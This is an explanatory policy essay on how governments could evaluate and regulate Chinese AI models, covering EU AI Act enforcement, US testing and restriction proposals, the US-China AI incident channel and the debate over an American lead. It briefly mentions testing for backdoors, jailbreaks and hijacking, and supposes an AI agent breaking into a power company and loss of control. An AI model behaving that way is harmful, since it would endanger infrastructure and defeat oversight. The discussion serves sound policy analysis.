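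The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must then provide access, for example to an API or the source code. The Commission can then order the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines for inadequate safeguards can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

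No other foreign body has as much authority over a Chinese developer as the European Commission. But the EU AI Act excludes models a company uses only for research and development before putting them on the market, so the Commission has little authority over an unreleased model in Hangzhou that may never be released in Europe.

The Commission used these powers for the first time on 29 August, when it sent binding requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the German news agency dpa that several Chinese companies had received them, but did not name any.

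It is also unclear what the Commission asked the Chinese companies. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One asked developers about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab48 instead reports that more than 30 companies answered questions about safety and security. If Mondaq is right, the Chinese companies may only have had to answer questions about copyright. Either way, a request does not mean the Commission has found that a company broke the law.

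Companies can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, whose safety chapter generally calls for independent outside evaluators. The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included no Chinese developers. In October 2026, Arab48 named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral as signatories. The Act does not require developers to name their EU representatives publicly, so outsiders may not know whether DeepSeek or Moonshot has appointed one.

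The Commission is also still building its capacity to test. The Associated Press reported in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, published by KIRO 7, that the Commission was adding 38 people to its AI Office as enforcement began, and that they would monitor companies including DeepSeek. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) says the Commission is building secure test environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, but the article mentions no Chinese company.

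So far, European testers seem to treat Chinese models much as CAISI does. The Commission's Joint Research Centre runs Chinese open-weight models on its own servers and has not sought special access from the developers, according to the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua, which cites Politico. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has obtained access to advanced models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It is also testing several Chinese models, all of them open-weight.

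### Would a Chinese developer obey Brussels?

A developer with no staff or assets in Europe could ignore a fine, and a Chinese court would be unlikely to enforce it. The Commission's main threat is to cut the company off from European customers. That threat grows as Europeans come to rely on Chinese models. LB.ua reports that a leading German technology company is dropping Mistral in favour of Chinese models. But the more European companies rely on these models, the more a ban would hurt them, which may make the Commission slower to impose one.

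Beijing could also prevent European evaluation by restricting foreign access to Chinese models. According to The Decoder's *China eyes export curbs on its top AI models*, the Chinese commerce ministry held talks in mid-2026 with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including open and unreleased ones. If a developer never offered a model in Europe, it would have no obligations to the Commission for that model, and European testers could not download it.

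### Test, standardise, restrict

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, so an August 2026 essay in Just Security proposed working toward one in steps. CAISI would first test Chinese models routinely and publish the results within days, as it and UK AISI did with Kimi K3. The essay estimates that a robust testing body would cost $60 million a year, about six times what CAISI receives.

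NIST would then work with American developers to turn the tests into standards for a trustworthy model. The standards would cover backdoors, resistance to jailbreaks and hijacking, and "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary". According to the essay, these voluntary standards would spread through contracts, as NIST's rules for protecting sensitive government information did among defence contractors.

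Cloud companies and coding platforms would be the main targets, since they bring Chinese models to American users. They currently do little to check these models. Just Security found only one major provider, Microsoft, that had publicly claimed to have specifically tested a Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1. Microsoft now states in its documentation that it has not evaluated the models it doesn't sell directly, and it leaves that evaluation to customers.

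In the last step, the Commerce Department would restrict models on the basis of the results. It already runs a programme on information and communications technology that can block transactions involving technology from foreign adversaries. Under it, the department could bar American companies from hosting a Chinese model or sending traffic to a Chinese API. There are two precedents:

- Kaspersky, June 2024: the equivalent of this ban on one company's products would be to name a developer such as Moonshot, on the basis of ties to the Chinese security services.
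- Connected vehicles, January 2025: the department defined a type of technology and banned it from any supplier under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. Test results could define the type of model and the uses that a similar AI rule would cover.

Just Security prefers the vehicle precedent because a rule based on published tests should persuade allies more easily and stand up better in court. It also wouldn't require proof that a particular company works with Chinese intelligence.

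### Problems with the proposal

The Kaspersky ban worked partly by stopping updates. From late September 2024, the company could no longer send American customers the updates that antivirus software needs to stay useful. A downloaded model keeps working without updates, so a similar ban would have much less effect on people who already have the weights. A rule for hosting companies would still matter, because few people can run a model with trillions of parameters on their own hardware, but it would not stop a foreign criminal who rents servers elsewhere.

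A rule covering weights might also fail in court. The Commerce Department's programme rests on a law that does not let the president regulate "informational materials". In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on that exception when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. Nobody knows yet whether model weights would count as informational materials.

The standard is also weak because it doesn't score security separately from ideological alignment. A model built to satisfy the CAC's rules on socialist values would probably fail the ideological test however secure it was. According to Just Security, on present evidence no Chinese model would come close to passing the standards. If developers can't pass without building a separate model for export, they have little reason to improve the parts they could fix. Scoring security separately would give them credit for progress such as GLM-5.2's resistance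 to hijacking.

The essay's last objective, to "degrade" China's AI developers through stronger export controls and sanctions on companies that copy American models, creates the greatest difficulty. CAISI can test published weights without Moonshot's cooperation, but would need it to see unreleased models, training data or accident logs. Moonshot would have strong reason to refuse if the inspectors' government was trying to cut off its supply of chips, particularly since those records might show which chips it had used. OpenAI would presumably refuse Shanghai AI Laboratory for similar reasons. A tester from a third country, such as Singapore, might have a better chance of gaining access to both companies.

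Events in November 2026 give this objection only partial support. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Such rentals were expected to provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, according to an estimate in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. China's commerce ministry said that the limits violated understandings between Xi and Trump, and it threatened countermeasures. Yet the two leaders met in Shenzhen three days after the new limits, and the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). The dispute did not stop the governments from talking, but no one has tested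 whether companies under pressure would open their laboratories to outside evaluators.

### A network without China, and China's own proposal

Ten governments already share testing methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Japan and Singapore, but not China. Just Security suggests that close partners in the network should run standing joint assessments of Chinese models and bring in testers from other countries, such as India, Israel and Taiwan. Results from several governments would be harder to dismiss as American protectionism. But the assessments would still cover only published models, because the network has no authority over any developer.

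China could contribute to the technical work if the members let it in. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which already uses British testing software, would be a more useful representative than CnAISDA, which had no apparent testing role in 2025. Shared methods would at least let researchers compare Chinese and British test results for DeepSeek.

In July 2025 China's Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters provisionally planned for Shanghai. As China first described it, the organisation would promote joint innovation, help poorer countries benefit from AI, and align national rules and standards. It might therefore help produce common testing standards. The original proposal did not mention inspectors or a power to examine a company's models, and an institution based in Shanghai would have to be unusually independent to criticise a Chinese developer.

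Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that Beijing wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI. American participation looks unlikely. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

### What the US–China dialogue has produced

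The two governments have made more progress on their own. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks. According to Wallstreetcn, China's commerce ministry described the talks, which Bessent led with Vice-Premier He Lifeng, as the first AI dialogue between the two countries.

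Days later, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue, with the next exchange in November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* found that the two governments described the outcome in similar terms, except that Trump preferred "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

The most promising item for evaluators is Bessent's statement on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). This exchange would not let Americans test Chinese models, but if Chinese officials learned how CAISI and UK AISI test whether models help with hacking or weapons, they might ask their own developers to run similar tests.

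Little of this has appeared in writing. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) says neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to National Public Radio's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (KJZZ, 2026).

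The dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. As of early December, neither government appears to have published an account of it, and it is unclear whether the meeting took place. The November exchange has therefore produced no public commitment on testing.

### Who would report what?

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, explains a practical problem with the channel. A government can pass on only what it knows, so both countries first need rules that make AI companies report serious incidents to their own government. The two countries then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to share.

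China may be closer to meeting the first condition, because its four-hour reporting rule is already in force, while the American federal mandate has no stated penalty. But neither country's rules clearly cover harmless misbehaviour on a developer's own machines.

The second condition depends on what counts as an "incident". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary on Wallstreetcn, goes further. It calls for common definitions of major risk and serious loss of control, deadlines for reporting, a list of what each side must share, and consequences for a government that doesn't report. The commentary comes from an account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster and cites people involved in the negotiations, so some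 Chinese officials may be open to fairly strict rules.

The channel is mainly meant to prevent a misunderstanding. If a Chinese AI agent broke into an American power company, Beijing could quickly say it was an accident. Washington would find this easier to believe if the channel carried technical records rather than assurances. Even then, the information would go to a government, which might keep it secret from evaluators and customers.

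Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar writing in the Chinese magazine Caixin, argues that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If both countries adopted the same pre-release duties, each could leave enforcement to its own regulators. Chinese developers would then be legally bound without having to admit foreigners, but foreigners would have to trust the CAC's word that a developer had complied.

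### How much of a lead is enough?

Trust also affects whether American companies can slow down. Dario Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will overtake them if they slow by more. He therefore wants to keep the lead as large as possible.

His argument treats the lead as a budget. Suppose American developers are L months ahead, measured in months of progress at normal speed, and reduce their speed to a fraction s of normal for T months. If China continues at full speed, the lead shrinks by (1 − s)T, so they keep it as long as

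(1 − s)T < L.

American developers with a six-month lead could work at half speed for just under a year and still be ahead. They could do so for longer if Chinese developers partly depend on American progress, for example by training on American models' answers. If American developers work at a fraction s of full speed for a time T, and a share c of their slowdown carries over to China, their lead shrinks by (1 − c)(1 − s)T. With c at one half, they could work at half speed for almost two years before losing a six-month lead.

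Qian doubts that Americans would ever spend the budget. On a visit to Washington, she asked people who wanted a larger lead how large it had to be, and none had a clear answer. She concludes that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better".

She also thinks the usual reasons for expecting China to catch up suddenly are weak. One is that Chinese researchers are returning home, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Another is that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and more power does not make up for a shortage of advanced chips.

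Her evidence that no lead will ever be enough is weaker. It comes from conversations and the direction of American policy, which show that people haven't said how large a lead would be enough, not that no lead would satisfy them. American developers could prove her wrong by committing in advance to slow down by, say, half of whatever lead an agreed evaluator measured.

Amodei and Qian also make different assumptions about verification. Amodei's budget is useful only if someone can measure the lead, but it doesn't depend on verifying a Chinese promise to slow down, because he is describing what democracies can do without China's agreement. Qian relies on public evaluations, which cover only released models. If a Chinese company kept a much better model to itself, Amodei's budget would be too large and Qian's reassurance would be wrong.

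Access to unreleased Chinese models would therefore help settle part of the dispute. If public tests put the American lead at between four and eight months, a cautious American developer would slow down by no more than four. If inspectors inside the Chinese laboratories could narrow the range to between five and seven months, the developer could slow down by five, even though the midpoint would still be six. If American developers then still refused to slow down at all, Qian's explanation would look much more plausible than Amodei's.

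Tighter export controls, Amodei's preferred way of enlarging the budget, might add a few months to the lead, but they could also make it harder to measure by giving Chinese developers another reason to keep inspectors out. Suppose the estimated lead went from between four and eight months to between four and twelve, with the wider range due to nobody being able to see what the Chinese companies were doing. The midpoint would be two months higher, but a cautious developer could still slow down by only four months.
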